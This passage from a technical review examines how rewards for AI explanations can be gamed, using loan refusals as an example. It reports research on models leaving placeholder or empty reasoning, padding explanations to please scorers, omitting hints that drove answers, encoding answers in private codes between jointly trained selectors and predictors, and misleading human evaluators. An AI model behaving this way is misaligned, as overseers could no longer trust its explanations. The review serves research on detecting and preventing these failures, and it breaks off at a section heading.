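| Debt and missed payments | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| The same, plus an invented bankruptcy | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| "The standard for approval" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The verifier gives the invented bankruptcy claim a score of 0.05. The conclusion that a loan would go unpaid now depends on that claim, so it also drops to 0.05 and no longer supports the refusal. When the reward was a reader's accuracy, an invented bankruptcy could be rewarded.

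The text about "the standard" has perfect soundness because it contains no claim that the verifier can fault. The geometric mean gives it 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.33. The Monday explanation also scores 0, unless the system classifies the date under one of the three criteria.

### Learning from verdicts that are all correct

Sun and colleagues use these scores to choose pairs for DPO. For each comparison in their training data, they collect eight verdicts with explanations, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. Each gets a total score of (*O* + 0.5*Q*)/1.5, where *O* is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, and *Q* is the score for the explanation. If the eight include both correct and incorrect verdicts, they pair the response with the highest total with the one with the lowest.

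Under this rule, a correct verdict always scores higher than an incorrect one. The Monday explanation for refusing would get a total of 0.67, while a flawless argument for approving would get 0.33. DeCert would still score the careful weighing that narrowly favored "approve" below the Monday explanation because, like the outcome reward, it treats the recorded decision as correct.

DeCert's new step applies when all the verdicts are correct, a case in which GRPO with an outcome reward would have nothing to learn from. DeCert pairs the highest-scoring explanation with the lowest-scoring one if their scores differ by more than 0.25. In one of these pairs, the question was how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 trillion meters. One reply correctly answered 6.62 hours, and the other made a conversion error and answered about five minutes. Both explanations supported the correct reply. The one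 that identified the error scored 0.98. The other scored 0.49 because it accepted five minutes as factually correct and supported the correct reply partly for its "standard simplification" of the speed of light.

About 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs were of this kind. Across RM-Bench and JudgeBench, Qwen3-8B averaged 64.1 with DeCert and 60.9 when Sun and colleagues built the training data from verdict correctness alone. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 54.8 with DeCert and 51.2 without it.

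The explanations also improved when Sun and colleagues scored them against RationaleRM's expert points, which DeCert doesn't use in training. The score rose from 0.206 before training to 0.221 without the same-verdict pairs and 0.262 with them. (They used the ranked score from RationaleRM's reward, so these figures aren't comparable with RationaleRM's 37%.) This is good evidence that checking arguments without human reasons can bring a judge closer to human reasons. But the training comparisons and the expert points both come from HelpSteer3, so it doesn't show that the improvement would carry over to other kinds of decision.

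In another test, Sun and colleagues edited one reply to change an important issue, then checked whether the judge's explanation changed to match. The Llama judge's explanations did so in 64.5% of cases before training and 88.9% afterwards. For the Qwen judge, the figures were 87.2% and 93.4%. The explanations evidently depend on what the replies contain, but the researchers caution that none of their tests shows that the explanations reflect how the judge decides.

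### What each check catches

To test whether all three scores are needed, Sun and colleagues damaged 2,000 explained verdicts in three ways. The table gives the percentage of damaged versions for which each score fell by more than 0.05.

| Damage | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5 | 24.0 | 19.5 | 89.5 |
| Key issues removed | 30.4 | 64.1 | 47.8 | 67.4 |
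| Verdict reversed | 1.0 | 7.0 | 95.5 | 92.0 |

Each score catches mainly the fault it was designed for, so dropping any of them would let more faults through. Omissions are the hardest to catch, and the combined score misses about a third of them.

They also made two harmless additions. The combined score wrongly fell in 20.5% of cases when they added a true but irrelevant detail, and in 16.5% when they added a real but minor advantage of the losing reply. An explanation for refusing a loan might likewise score lower if it mentions that the applicant has held the same job for ten years. A model trained this way could learn to leave out points against its decision.

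The choice of average made a large difference on RM-Bench. When Sun and colleagues used an ordinary average to build the training pairs, the Llama judge gave the correct verdict with the replies in both orders on 43.0% of RM-Bench, against 52.9% with the geometric mean. Without any same-verdict pairs, the figure was 46.7%, so pairs chosen with the ordinary average seem to have been worse than none. This is odd, because the ordinary average caught nearly as many of the damaged explanations (2 to 5 percentage points fewer). On JudgeBench, the choice made a difference of only two points. Repeating the training a few times would show how much of the RM-Bench gap is due to chance.

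### Counting telling phrases

In *The Answer Lies Within*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) use a much simpler automatic signal, a count of useful phrases. Their task is relation extraction, identifying how two people, places or organizations in a sentence are related. The model reads two sentences, explains what relation each expresses, and says whether the relations are the same. For example, "Gadahn is also known as Azzam al-Amriki" gives a person's other name. "Arcandor was known as Karstadt in 2000" is worded similarly but gives a company's other name, so the right answer is "no".

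The reward, called HIT@DICT, depends on a dictionary of phrases for each relation, which they build as follows.

1. The untrained model compares pairs of sentences that express the same relation.
2. A program keeps the explanations that end in the correct answer, "yes".
3. A language model reads up to five of these explanations for each relation and picks out the phrases that express it.
4. The program adds the words of the relation's own name.

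The dictionary for which school a person attended might include "enroll" and "attend". Each relation has only about ten phrases. If an explanation contains *h*<sub>ent</sub> different phrases about the type of person or thing and *h*<sub>rel</sub> about the relation, and is |*z*| words long, it scores

$$\frac{0.4\,h_{\text{ent}}+h_{\text{rel}}}{|z|/5}$$

The reward averages this score over the relations in the two sentences, and the model receives it only if its answer is correct. A 50-word explanation with one phrase of the first kind and three of the second scores 0.34. Cutting it to 25 words without losing a phrase would double the score. Repeating a phrase adds nothing, but a text consisting only of different dictionary phrases would score extremely well. The explanations got shorter in training, to between 75 and 90 tokens, but they did not become lists of phrases.

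Adding HIT@DICT to an accuracy reward raised Qwen2.5-14B's F1 on the NYT29 dataset from 27.7% to 48.1%. On the TACRED dataset, it made hardly any difference (32.2% and 32.6%). For Phi-4, the gains were 4.0 and 3.0 points. Qwen's large gain on NYT29 is partly due to a weak baseline, since training on accuracy alone barely changed the model there.

Guo and colleagues also had two annotators rate explanations from both models on both datasets. They sampled equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers so that a more accurate model wouldn't score higher just for being right more often. An explanation could earn one point for summarizing each sentence well, one for a reasonable account of whether the relations matched, and one for describing relations at the same level of detail as the dataset's labels. Across the 160 explanations rated at each stage, the average works out at 1.9 out of 3 before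 training, 2.0 after training on accuracy alone, and 2.5 with HIT@DICT. But the dictionary contains words from the dataset's labels, so the ratings, through the third point, partly measure what the reward already encouraged.

Guo and colleagues report that the method hardly depends on which language model picks out the phrases. Replacing GPT-4o with Qwen produced nearly the same dictionary and the same F1, 48.1%. Testing a dictionary of unrelated words would have been more useful, because it would have shown how much of the gain came from the phrases themselves.

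A bank could build such a dictionary from its model's correct decisions without any human-written reasons. But "refuse" would be in the dictionary for refusals, so restating the decision would earn credit. The phrase "missed payments" would also earn credit, even in an explanation that the applicant had no missed payments. The dictionary would contain only reasons the untrained model gives, so if that model's explanations seldom mention an applicant's district, the dictionary would seldom include it either.

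### Good reasons that are missing from the reference

Suppose the loan officer wrote down only the missed payments, and a model refuses the loan because repayments take half of the applicant's income. Both reasons are good, but R-Align and RationaleRM would each give the model no reward. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that different valid reasons can support the same verdict, but say this is rarely a problem in practice because strong models' explanations usually agree with the references.

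Their figures partly support this. Only 11.7% of GPT-5's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 were spurious when it reasoned before answering. Gemini 3 Pro's 5.6% is weaker evidence, because Gemini also wrote the references and checked the explanations against them. The checking seems reliable, since people who repeated it on 53 cases largely agreed with Gemini, with an F1 of 0.90. But they only checked whether explanations matched the reference, so their results don't show how often an explanation that failed the check gave a different but good reason.

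The reply is also less convincing for loans. A chatbot response often loses a comparison because of a single clear mistake, such as a wrong calculation, which any competent judge should mention. But a loan application can have several problems, each serious enough to justify a refusal.

DeCert is more flexible, but it also relies on a reference, its list of issues. A valid reason that isn't on the list doesn't count toward coverage. Sun and colleagues compared such lists with issues that people had identified in 500 comparisons. GPT-4o-mini, the model they chose to list the issues, found only 29% of the human issues, and 32% of the issues it listed matched human ones. The larger GPT-4o found 30% of the human issues. People overlook things too, so a mismatch isn't always the model's error. Still, a list that misses most of what people noticed is a weak basis for judging whether an explanation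 is complete. Soundness and decision support don't use the list, which limits the effect of its gaps.

The models that extract and verify the claims can also be wrong, and they may make the same errors as the model that wrote the explanation. If both treat five minutes as a plausible answer, the false claim passes. DeCert somewhat reduces this risk by scoring only eight finished explanations per comparison, so the model in training can't try new wordings on the checkers. If the score were a reward in reinforcement learning, the model could do that and learn shortcuts that raise the score.

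No study compares the two approaches under the same conditions. In Sun and colleagues' tests, R-Align's published 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 60.7 on the two benchmarks, compared with 64.1 for DeCert and 60.9 for their own outcome-only judge. But R-Align's judge was trained on different data, so the difference may have little to do with how the two methods score explanations.

A bank whose archive contains no reasons would probably do best to combine the two checks. Officers could write down their reasons for a few hundred new decisions, and the bank could use these to correct the list of issues before scoring explanations of the old decisions. Decision support would also be useful for checking the decisions themselves. If an officer refused someone with modest debts because of their district, no explanation that stuck to the facts and the bank's policy would support the refusal well.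 DPO would still train the model to prefer the best of a poor set of explanations, but somebody at the bank should look again at any file whose best explanation scores badly.

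## Does rewarding correct decisions improve the explanations?

Researchers disagree about whether rewarding correct decisions improves the explanations. An outcome reward gives the same reward to every explanation that ends in the right decision, but training will still favor sound explanations on average if they end in the right decision more often. RationaleRM found that training models that judge chatbot replies on verdicts alone made their reasons less like the experts'. Results in mathematics are more encouraging. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether the model needs its reasoning to get the answer.

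### Measuring whether the reasoning matters

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied puzzles that a program can check. They used two measures. *Causal importance* is how much the model's confidence in its answer changes when researchers cut its reasoning short. If *p*<sub>k</sub> is the probability of the model's final answer after the first *k* of *T* tokens of reasoning, the score is

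$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is the average of the two probabilities' KL divergences from their midpoint. It is 0 when the probabilities are equal and at most 0.69 nats.

Suppose we cut the reasoning at four points, the last being its end, and the probabilities are 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The divergence between 0.5 and 0.9 is about 0.10, so the score is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 0.05. If the first two probabilities were 0.1, the score would be about 0.18. The score also depends on when the model settles on an answer. If one sentence at the start determines the answer and the rest elaborates, the score is low even though the answer depends on the reasoning.

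*Sufficiency* is whether the reasoning leads to a definite answer by itself. A program deletes the answer from the text, and a verifier, GPT-4o-mini, infers the answer from the remaining reasoning, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if both answers match and 0 otherwise. Simulatability instead measures what the explanation adds when the question is already given.

The loan explanation about debt would probably score 1, since it points to a refusal with or without the form. The one about "the standard for approval" probably would too, because it still contains a verdict after the word "refuse" is deleted. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is permissive, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

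### Forty puzzles

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, separately on 40 kinds of puzzle, using only an outcome reward. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 of the 40, which suggests that the model's answer was largely fixed before it began to reason.

The results varied a lot by task. In geometry, the model learned to write out slopes and intersections. When it had to rotate, mirror and crop grids of numbers, its accuracy improved but its reasoning shrank to a list of the operations it was supposed to perform. By the end of its training on a number puzzle called futoshiki, another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, was writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

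To test whether the reasoning helped, the researchers also trained the model to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that answered directly did about 5 percentage points better on average. On the other tasks, the model that reasoned first did 18 points better. So the reasoning became empty mostly on tasks where the model didn't need it. In terms of the sum over explanations, the model had become more likely to answer correctly after whatever it wrote, but its explanations had not improved.

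Sufficiency and causal importance both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Gains in accuracy correlated with gains in sufficiency (rank correlation 0.57) but not clearly with gains in causal importance (0.17). On tasks where the reasoning was clear before training, it also tended to be clear afterward.

Yu and colleagues found a better result on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. But neither causal importance nor sufficiency measures whether the reasoning is sound, and the reasoning is wrong in their own example of an improved solution. The problem asks for the area between two V-shaped lines, one upside down, which form a square of area 4.5. The trained model instead describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of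 1.5, and it gets the right answer because that triangle also has an area of 4.5.

### Two remedies

One remedy is to show the model some good reasoning before reinforcement learning starts. Yu and colleagues tested this on eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, using step-by-step solutions written by a stronger model, o3-mini. Without these examples, causal importance ended at about 0.05, sufficiency below 0.1 and accuracy around 30%. Two or eight examples raised sufficiency to around 0.45 to 0.5. With 64 examples, sufficiency reached about 0.65 and causal importance about 0.4. With 512, sufficiency reached 0.75. Accuracy with the larger sets ended between roughly 50% and 63%.

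This is encouraging for a bank, which could ask its officers to explain 64 new decisions. It also suggests that the outcome reward can preserve good reasoning more easily than create it.

The other remedy needs no examples. It adds one of the measures, *S*, to the reward:

$$R=R_{\text{outcome}}+w\,S$$

A weight *w* of 1 worked best. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. A model could raise its sufficiency by copying the question into its reasoning, so that the verifier no longer needs the question separately. To check for this, Yu and colleagues rescored the texts with a stricter test that also deletes any restatement of the question. Sufficiency still rose, so copying doesn't explain the whole improvement.

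The new reasoning contained more concrete steps and calculations, but some of them were wrong. One puzzle is to find how many swaps would make the digits 11111000000 alternate. A model rewarded for sufficiency counted ten swaps for each of two patterns, then gave the answer as −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps". Swapping three pairs of digits would make them alternate. On the same kind of puzzle, a model rewarded for causal importance filled two lists with unexplained numbers and gave the answer as 557. If a model states an answer in its reasoning and then copies it, the reasoning will score as causally important however the model got the answer.

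### The argument that it does help

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, make the best case for the outcome reward. Let *p* be the probability that the model reasons soundly, α the probability that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the same probability for unsound reasoning. The average reward is *p*α + (1 − *p*)β, so the average advantages are

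$$A_{\text{sound}}=(1-p)(\alpha-\beta),\qquad A_{\text{unsound}}=-p(\alpha-\beta)$$

Wen and colleagues also divide by the spread of rewards, which doesn't change the signs. Training makes sound reasoning more likely if α is greater than β. They call this assumption *logical coherence* and accept that training can reinforce bad reasoning when the assumption doesn't hold.

How strongly training favors sound reasoning depends on the gap between α and β. The table uses the earlier example of a model that reasons soundly on 30% of its attempts and is right in 90% of those.

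| Otherwise, the model | β | Advantage if sound | Advantage if unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses a number with thousands of possible values | about 0 | +0.63 | −0.27 |
| Guesses between two options | 0.50 | +0.28 | −0.12 |
| Always says "refuse", and the bank refuses 80% | 0.80 | +0.07 | −0.03 |
| Predicts the decision from the form, whatever it writes | 0.95 | −0.035 | +0.015 |

The push toward sound reasoning is nine times as strong in the first row as in the third. In the last row the push reverses, because a careful argument sometimes leads to a different decision from the officer's. The theorem is correct, but whether it applies to loans depends on a number the bank would have to measure.

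Wen and colleagues also have good experimental evidence from mathematics. Earlier research found that a model without this training often catches up with a trained one if it can make enough attempts at each problem. Wen and colleagues argue that many of the untrained model's right answers come from flawed reasoning, so they counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both the right answer and correct reasoning. By this measure, Qwen2.5-32B did clearly better after training on AIME 2024 and 2025, two difficult competitions, even when each model had 1,024 attempts at each problem. The improvement was smaller on two easier tests, and there was none on Minerva, a fifth test that includes many physics problems.

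They also ran the training themselves and tracked the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning. This share rose from the first steps and kept rising. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but it still reached many of those answers through flawed reasoning.

Wen and colleagues used a model with only 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning, a weakness in a study of competition mathematics. They had it check each solution several times and confirmed some of its hardest judgements by hand. The gap on AIME remained even when they counted reasoning as correct only if it passed every check.

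In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that outcome rewards don't reliably improve reasoning, but their figures partly support Wen and colleagues. Claude judged the reasoning flawed in 26% of the correct answers sampled from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before reinforcement learning, and in 8% after training with an outcome reward alone. The drop is large enough to take seriously, though its size is uncertain because the two samples differ.

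### Why the results differ

Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, as the model stops relying on false associations, but it seems to have risen on many of Yu and colleagues' puzzles. The model learned to produce the right grid of numbers after an incomplete plan, and the more often it did so, the less training favored complete plans. A model can hardly learn to do this on AIME problems, because it can't get the answer without most of the calculation.

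This would explain why both groups could be right about their own tasks. It also fits the results on MATH, where reasoning is hard to skip and both of Yu and colleagues' measures rose. However, Wen and colleagues measured whether the reasoning was correct, while Yu and colleagues measured whether the model used it and whether a verifier could follow it. Nobody has scored the same training run in both ways.

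Written reasoning may also improve because the model gets better at choosing among responses it could already produce. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that outcome-based training changed models' final output but not how they internally represented arithmetic errors. This matters more to someone who wants the model to understand its mistakes than to someone who only wants a sound explanation.

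### Keeping the solutions with better steps

Ye and colleagues try to remove lucky answers from the training data with PROF, a method that uses a *process reward model* to score each step of a solution. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem, six of them correct, and training uses only four. PROF keeps two correct and two incorrect attempts, since a balanced group gives the clearest signal. It picks the correct attempts with the highest average step scores, after marking down those with only one step or far too many. It picks the incorrect attempts either by their weak steps or at random.

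PROF reduced the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning from 8% to 6% and raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 49.9% to 51.7%. When Ye and colleagues added the step scores to the reward instead, accuracy fell to 47.3%, and the model padded its solutions with repetitive steps. Using the scores to choose examples seems safer than training the model to maximize them.

The filter isn't very precise, though. When PROF removed the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions, it removed 66% of the flawed ones. Removing half at random would have removed 50%. Among the solutions it kept, the flawed share works out at about 18%, down from 26%.

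Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, suggest a reason for this. They collected solutions to mathematics and coding problems from Qwen2.5-7B and had people check the steps with help from programs. They then compared several rewards with the validity of the steps and the correctness of the final answer. An outcome reward matches correctness more closely than validity because it measures only the final answer, but two process reward models also matched correctness more closely. They scored lucky guesses about as highly as good solutions, and scored sound reasoning with a slip at the end almost as low as solutions that were wrong throughout.

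Wang and colleagues think this is because developers often train such models on solutions sorted by final answer. If so, a bank that trained a step scorer on its old decisions would have the same problem, because the scorer would learn to rate arguments for refusing highly whenever the officer had refused.

### Whether models mention the cues they use

A model's reasoning can be sound and still leave out what determined its answer. One way to test this is to put a hint in the question, find the cases where it changes the model's answer, and check whether the model mentions the hint in its reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used this test and found that models often don't mention the hint. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026), it was also one of the studies in which outcome-based training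 made reasoning more revealing at first, but the improvement then stalled or reversed.

Xiong and colleagues tracked this over 800 training steps on two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. Another model read the reasoning and judged whether a hint had influenced the answer. The score is that model's accuracy on influenced answers multiplied by its accuracy on the other answers. For example, accuracies of 80% and 75% would give a score of 0.60.

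| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Xiong and colleagues took the best result from the first 300 steps, which somewhat overstates the early gains. Still, the type of data clearly mattered. Training on science slightly lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score on science questions. Accuracy was a poor guide to scores, which sometimes fell when accuracy improved. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to more uniform responses and more attention to the question, rather than to greater dependence on the reasoning.

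Other results are less favorable. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning can raise the reward while the model's reasoning under-reports the shortcuts it takes. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that when models were trained to answer questions about images accurately, their reasoning generally became less faithful. Rewarding correct answers only when the reasoning supported them didn't solve the problem, because training collapsed onto shortcuts.

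### When people's judgements are the labels

Most of this evidence comes from problems with a provably right answer. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, studied people's average ratings of image quality, which are closer to a decision record. They rewarded models for matching the ratings and left the explanations unsupervised. Then they replaced a model's explanation with one for a different image, or with one the other version of the model had written for the same image. The table gives the rank correlation between the model's scores and people's ratings of the image.

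| Model | Own explanation | Explanation of another image | Other version's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| 7B, after training | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 32B, before training | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.79 |
| 32B, after training | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.66 |

Training made the explanations more useful, since the untrained models scored much better when given them. But the trained 7B model hardly needed them, as it scored an image almost as well when given an explanation of a different image. The larger model still depended on its explanations a good deal, though less than before training. An outcome reward can therefore make explanations more informative for a reader but less accurate as accounts of how the model decides.

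The gambling model, by contrast, still depended heavily on its explanations after training. This may be because comparing gambles takes arithmetic, while a model can judge a blurry photograph directly.

Li and colleagues also planted a meaningless cue. For about 90% of the training images, the instructions repeated a neutral sentence eight times if people had rated the image highly and gave it once if they had rated it poorly. When test images followed the same pattern, the correlation between the model's scores and people's ratings was 0.89, compared with 0.82 for a model trained with random repetitions. When the test images reversed the pattern, the first model's correlation fell to 0.59, while the other's stayed at about 0.82. In a bank's files, the length of the form or a branch code could be such a cue. The experiment measured only the scores, so it doesn't show whether the explanations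 mentioned the repetition.

### How far the puzzles apply

Larger models would probably do better than Yu and colleagues' results suggest. The decline was worst in their smallest model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, while sufficiency generally improved in the 7-billion-parameter model. Their models also had no previous training in writing out reasoning and were limited to 1,024 tokens for it. Current reasoning models are much better at this to begin with, and on tasks where the models' reasoning was clear at the start, it tended to stay clear.

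A larger model can answer more questions without reasoning, so size alone may not improve the explanations. Wen and colleagues and Li and colleagues each trained models with up to 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of DeepSeek-R1's size, so the results, good or bad, may not hold for the strongest models.

Rewarding correct decisions may improve explanations less for human decisions than for puzzles. Yu and colleagues favored tasks with many possible answers over yes-or-no ones, so their results provide little evidence about decisions like the bank's, which are easier to guess and may be biased.

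Adding causal importance to the reward would not help much with refusals. Suppose the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.8 before it starts reasoning, because the bank refuses 80% of applicants. Even if that probability stayed at 0.8 until the last word of the reasoning and then rose to 1, the reasoning's causal importance would be at most about 0.07. Yu and colleagues would count that as low, although the reasoning had removed all of the model's doubt.

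### An experiment that could settle it

The most useful experiment would vary how much the model needs its reasoning and keep everything else the same. It could go as follows.

1. Collect a few thousand loan decisions for which the officers wrote down their reasons at the time, and keep those reasons out of training.
2. Prepare two versions of each file. One states that repayments take half of the applicant's income. The other gives only the separate debts and payslips, so the model has to work this out.
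3. Train two copies of a model on each version with the same outcome reward. For one copy, apply the updates to the whole text. For the other, apply them only to the words of the decision, so that the reward can't directly reinforce an explanation.
4. Take the files that both copies decide correctly. Have people who don't know which copy wrote each explanation check it against the file and the officer's reasons.

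The experiment should compare explanations on the same files, because a trained model gets more hard cases right, and explanations of those cases may be worse just because the cases are hard. It should also use models of several sizes, including one with far more than 32 billion parameters.

If Wen and colleagues' argument extends to human decisions, the copy with updates to the whole text should write sound explanations more often. If it does so only when the model has to do the calculation, the outcome reward improves explanations only where the decision depends on them. The present evidence leads me to expect this result, which would mean that most lending decisions need another reward. Adding a planted cue like the repeated sentence to some of the files would also show whether the explanations mention what the model has learned to use.

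## How explanations earn reward without getting better

Every reward so far has had a weakness that training could exploit. An explanation can reveal the decision without giving reasons for it, appeal to whoever scores it, leave out what led to the decision, or stop matching the decision it is supposed to explain.

### A private code between writer and reader

Models that train together can leak the decision in a private code, which is harder to notice than a plain statement such as "This application does not meet the standard" because only those models can read it. The risk arises whenever two models learn together and the reward depends on how well one predicts from text that the other selected or wrote. Lei and colleagues trained a selector and a predictor this way on beer reviews.

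In an example from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), the selector keeps only the first word of every bad review and the last word of every good one. The predictor can detect which end of the review a word came from, so it is always right. Training rewards only short selections that predict the label, so these selections earn reward without explaining why a review is good or bad.

Nobody has to design such a code. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, describe how one can start by accident. Good and bad reviews contain full stops equally often, so a full stop is no evidence about the beer. But the predictor sees only what the selector keeps. Suppose the selector happens to keep a full stop in 55% of good reviews and 45% of bad ones. With equal numbers of each,

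$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{full stop})=0.5\quad\text{but}\quad P(\text{good}\mid\text{full stop kept})=0.55$$

The predictor learns to favor "good" when its input contains a full stop. The selector can then lower its loss by keeping full stops in good reviews more often, which makes the predictor rely on them more. In one example, which Liu and colleagues admit is cherry-picked, the selector kept only a full stop from a favorable review that described the beer as murky honey with a low head.

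A predictor trained on fragments that a selector had chosen at random, each about 10% of a review, reached roughly 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on whole reviews reached only 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence and the first predictor had learned to use something else. Its accuracy did not carry over well to new reviews, so it may have memorized the fragments rather than learned a code that works on reviews neither the selector nor the predictor has seen.

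*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) provides a better demonstration. It tests L2X, a method that trains a selector and a predictor together, on images of handwritten digits. Although the selector could show the predictor only one pixel from each image, the predictor classified 96.0% of the digits correctly. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position. A separate evaluator that had never trained with the selector was given the same pixels, and its accuracy was 11.4%, about what guessing among ten digits would give.

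They also prove that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the best strategy under this kind of training needs at most one selected feature. On a loan form with twenty fields and two possible decisions, for example, the selector could encode the decision by highlighting the applicant's name for approvals and the date for refusals.

Free text offers even more room to encode the answer, since the choice between two synonyms can carry a yes-or-no decision. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, report a task in which explanations written by a language model encoded the answer. This can be a problem even if no second model trained with the writer, because a reader trained on the finished explanations can learn their regularities.

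### Breaking the code

One repair looks at the words that the selector leaves out. If the selection is only a code, the useful words must still be among the rest. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* therefore adds another predictor, which sees only the leftover words, and penalizes the selector by

$$\max(L_{\text{kept}}-L_{\text{left}}+h,\;0)$$

where *L*<sub>kept</sub> and *L*<sub>left</sub> are the losses of the two predictors and *h* is a margin. Take a margin of 0.2 and a loss of 0.3 on the kept words. If the leftover words predict the rating easily, with a loss of 0.1, the penalty is 0.4. If the selector keeps the useful words, so that the loss on the rest rises to 0.6, the penalty disappears.

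The table gives the results for ratings of a beer's appearance when each selector could keep 10% of the words. Precision is the share of the selected words that fall within passages people had marked. Two of the selectors also received a rating that another classifier had predicted from the whole review.

| Selector | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| Original method, with leftover check | 83.5% | 86.5% |
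| Also receives a guess at the rating | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| Also receives a guess, with leftover check | 86.2% | 85.7% |

Giving the selector the guess improved accuracy but made the explanations much worse, because the selector could now mainly pass the guess along. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would have chosen that version. The leftover check restored the explanations' precision but lowered accuracy by about one point.

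The check is incomplete, though, because on a harder version of the task a predictor could still get 73.6% of the ratings right from the leftover words. The check also doesn't distinguish a reason from a coincidence. In one example, the task was to identify the relation between "software" and "company" in a sentence about someone who worked for a software company to pay off college loans. The repaired selector also kept "loans", which the researchers suspect was correlated with the label in the data.

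REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' fix, trains the predictor on random selections of features, so it has no code to learn. The selector must then choose features that help this predictor. On the digits, REAL-X scored 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with the separate evaluator. Two other jointly trained methods scored about 93% with their own predictors but only 50.3% and 56.9% with the evaluator. Two radiologists compared four methods on 50 chest X-rays, judging whether the highlighted areas were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the others ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

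Retraining the evaluator on the selector's own choices would not have worked, because the evaluator could then learn the code too. This is a problem for free-text explanations, which have no obvious equivalent to keeping a random set of pixels. The bank could train its reader on explanations by other writers, as long as those writers had not learned the same tricks.

Liu and colleagues look for the code directly. They train an attacker to select words from a review that make the predictor give the wrong rating. If the attacker selects only a full stop from a bad review and the predictor rates the review as good, the predictor has been relying on full stops. They then train the predictor to give both ratings equal probability whenever it sees the attacker's selection. This depends on the attacker finding the pattern. Liu and colleagues warn that earlier fixes, including ones that check against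 the full text, can still fail.

### Pleasing the scorer

The explanation about debt ends, "A further loan would probably go unpaid." Changing "would probably" to "will certainly" makes the explanation less accurate, but perhaps more impressive. If the reward is based on a model's or a person's rating of the explanation, this change may increase it.

Language models used as judges have shown several such biases. One of Lai and colleagues' judges praised a comforting reply for its bullet points, and He and colleagues found reward models that gave higher scores to padded or pompous replies. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, list a preference for length among the known problems with reward models.

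When we select explanations by a judge's score, the judge's preference for length can greatly reduce the gain in quality. Suppose the score is an explanation's quality plus a bonus for length, where the two are independent and normally distributed, and the bonus has twice the standard deviation of quality. If we keep the best-scoring of 16 explanations, on average four-fifths of the rise in score comes from length. Quality improves by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with about 1.8 if the judge ignored length. Training can also make explanations longer than any the model wrote before, which selection cannot.

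Ferreira and colleagues mention two existing fixes: combining several reward models, and adjusting the reward for known faults such as length bias. Combining models helps if their biases differ, but models trained on similar preferences will probably share some. One paper on this approach reports in its subtitle that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". A crude length penalty would favor the empty explanation about "the standard" over the one about debt, which is longer because it contains reasons.

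Human judges can be misled too. Ferreira and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), for explanations that deceived evaluators who had limited time. But Kirchner and colleagues' contractors also made more mistakes after a model was trained with rewards only for correctness, so solutions can become harder to check even when training doesn't reward persuading people.

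A more recent trial by Shu and colleagues suggests basing the reward on the decisions people make instead of their opinion of the explanation. But this requires cases with known answers, and an unsound explanation that persuades people to make the right decision earns the same reward as a sound one.

### Leaving out what drove the decision

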